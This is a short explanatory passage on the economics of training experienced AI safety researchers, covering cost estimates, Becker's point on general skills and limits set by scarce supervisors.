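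Training more researchers addresses the scarcity directly. Romer wanted the government to pay universities to produce more science graduates instead of only paying companies to hire them. Research grants can also fund some of this training. One of two methods in a July 2026 working paper from the Congressional Budget Office estimates the value of federal research money from its effect on the number and education of researchers (Conversable Economist's *How much does federal R&D pay off* (2026)).

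AI safety is short of experienced researchers, not graduates. Suppose three years of supervised work cost $900,000 per person, and 80% of trainees then spend ten years in the field. Each year of experienced work would cost about $112,000 in training, plus a salary. That is much cheaper than paying $2.0 million a year to bid for an additional researcher.

Employers may still provide too little of this training. As the economist Gary Becker explained in 1964, a company has little reason to pay for general skills that its workers can take to a competitor. A nonprofit that spends three years training someone may lose them to a lab that paid nothing for the training.

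Training also takes time from supervisors, who are already scarce, so it can't expand suddenly. It helps only if trainees become experienced before dangerous AI arrives and AI agents can't do the same work by then.
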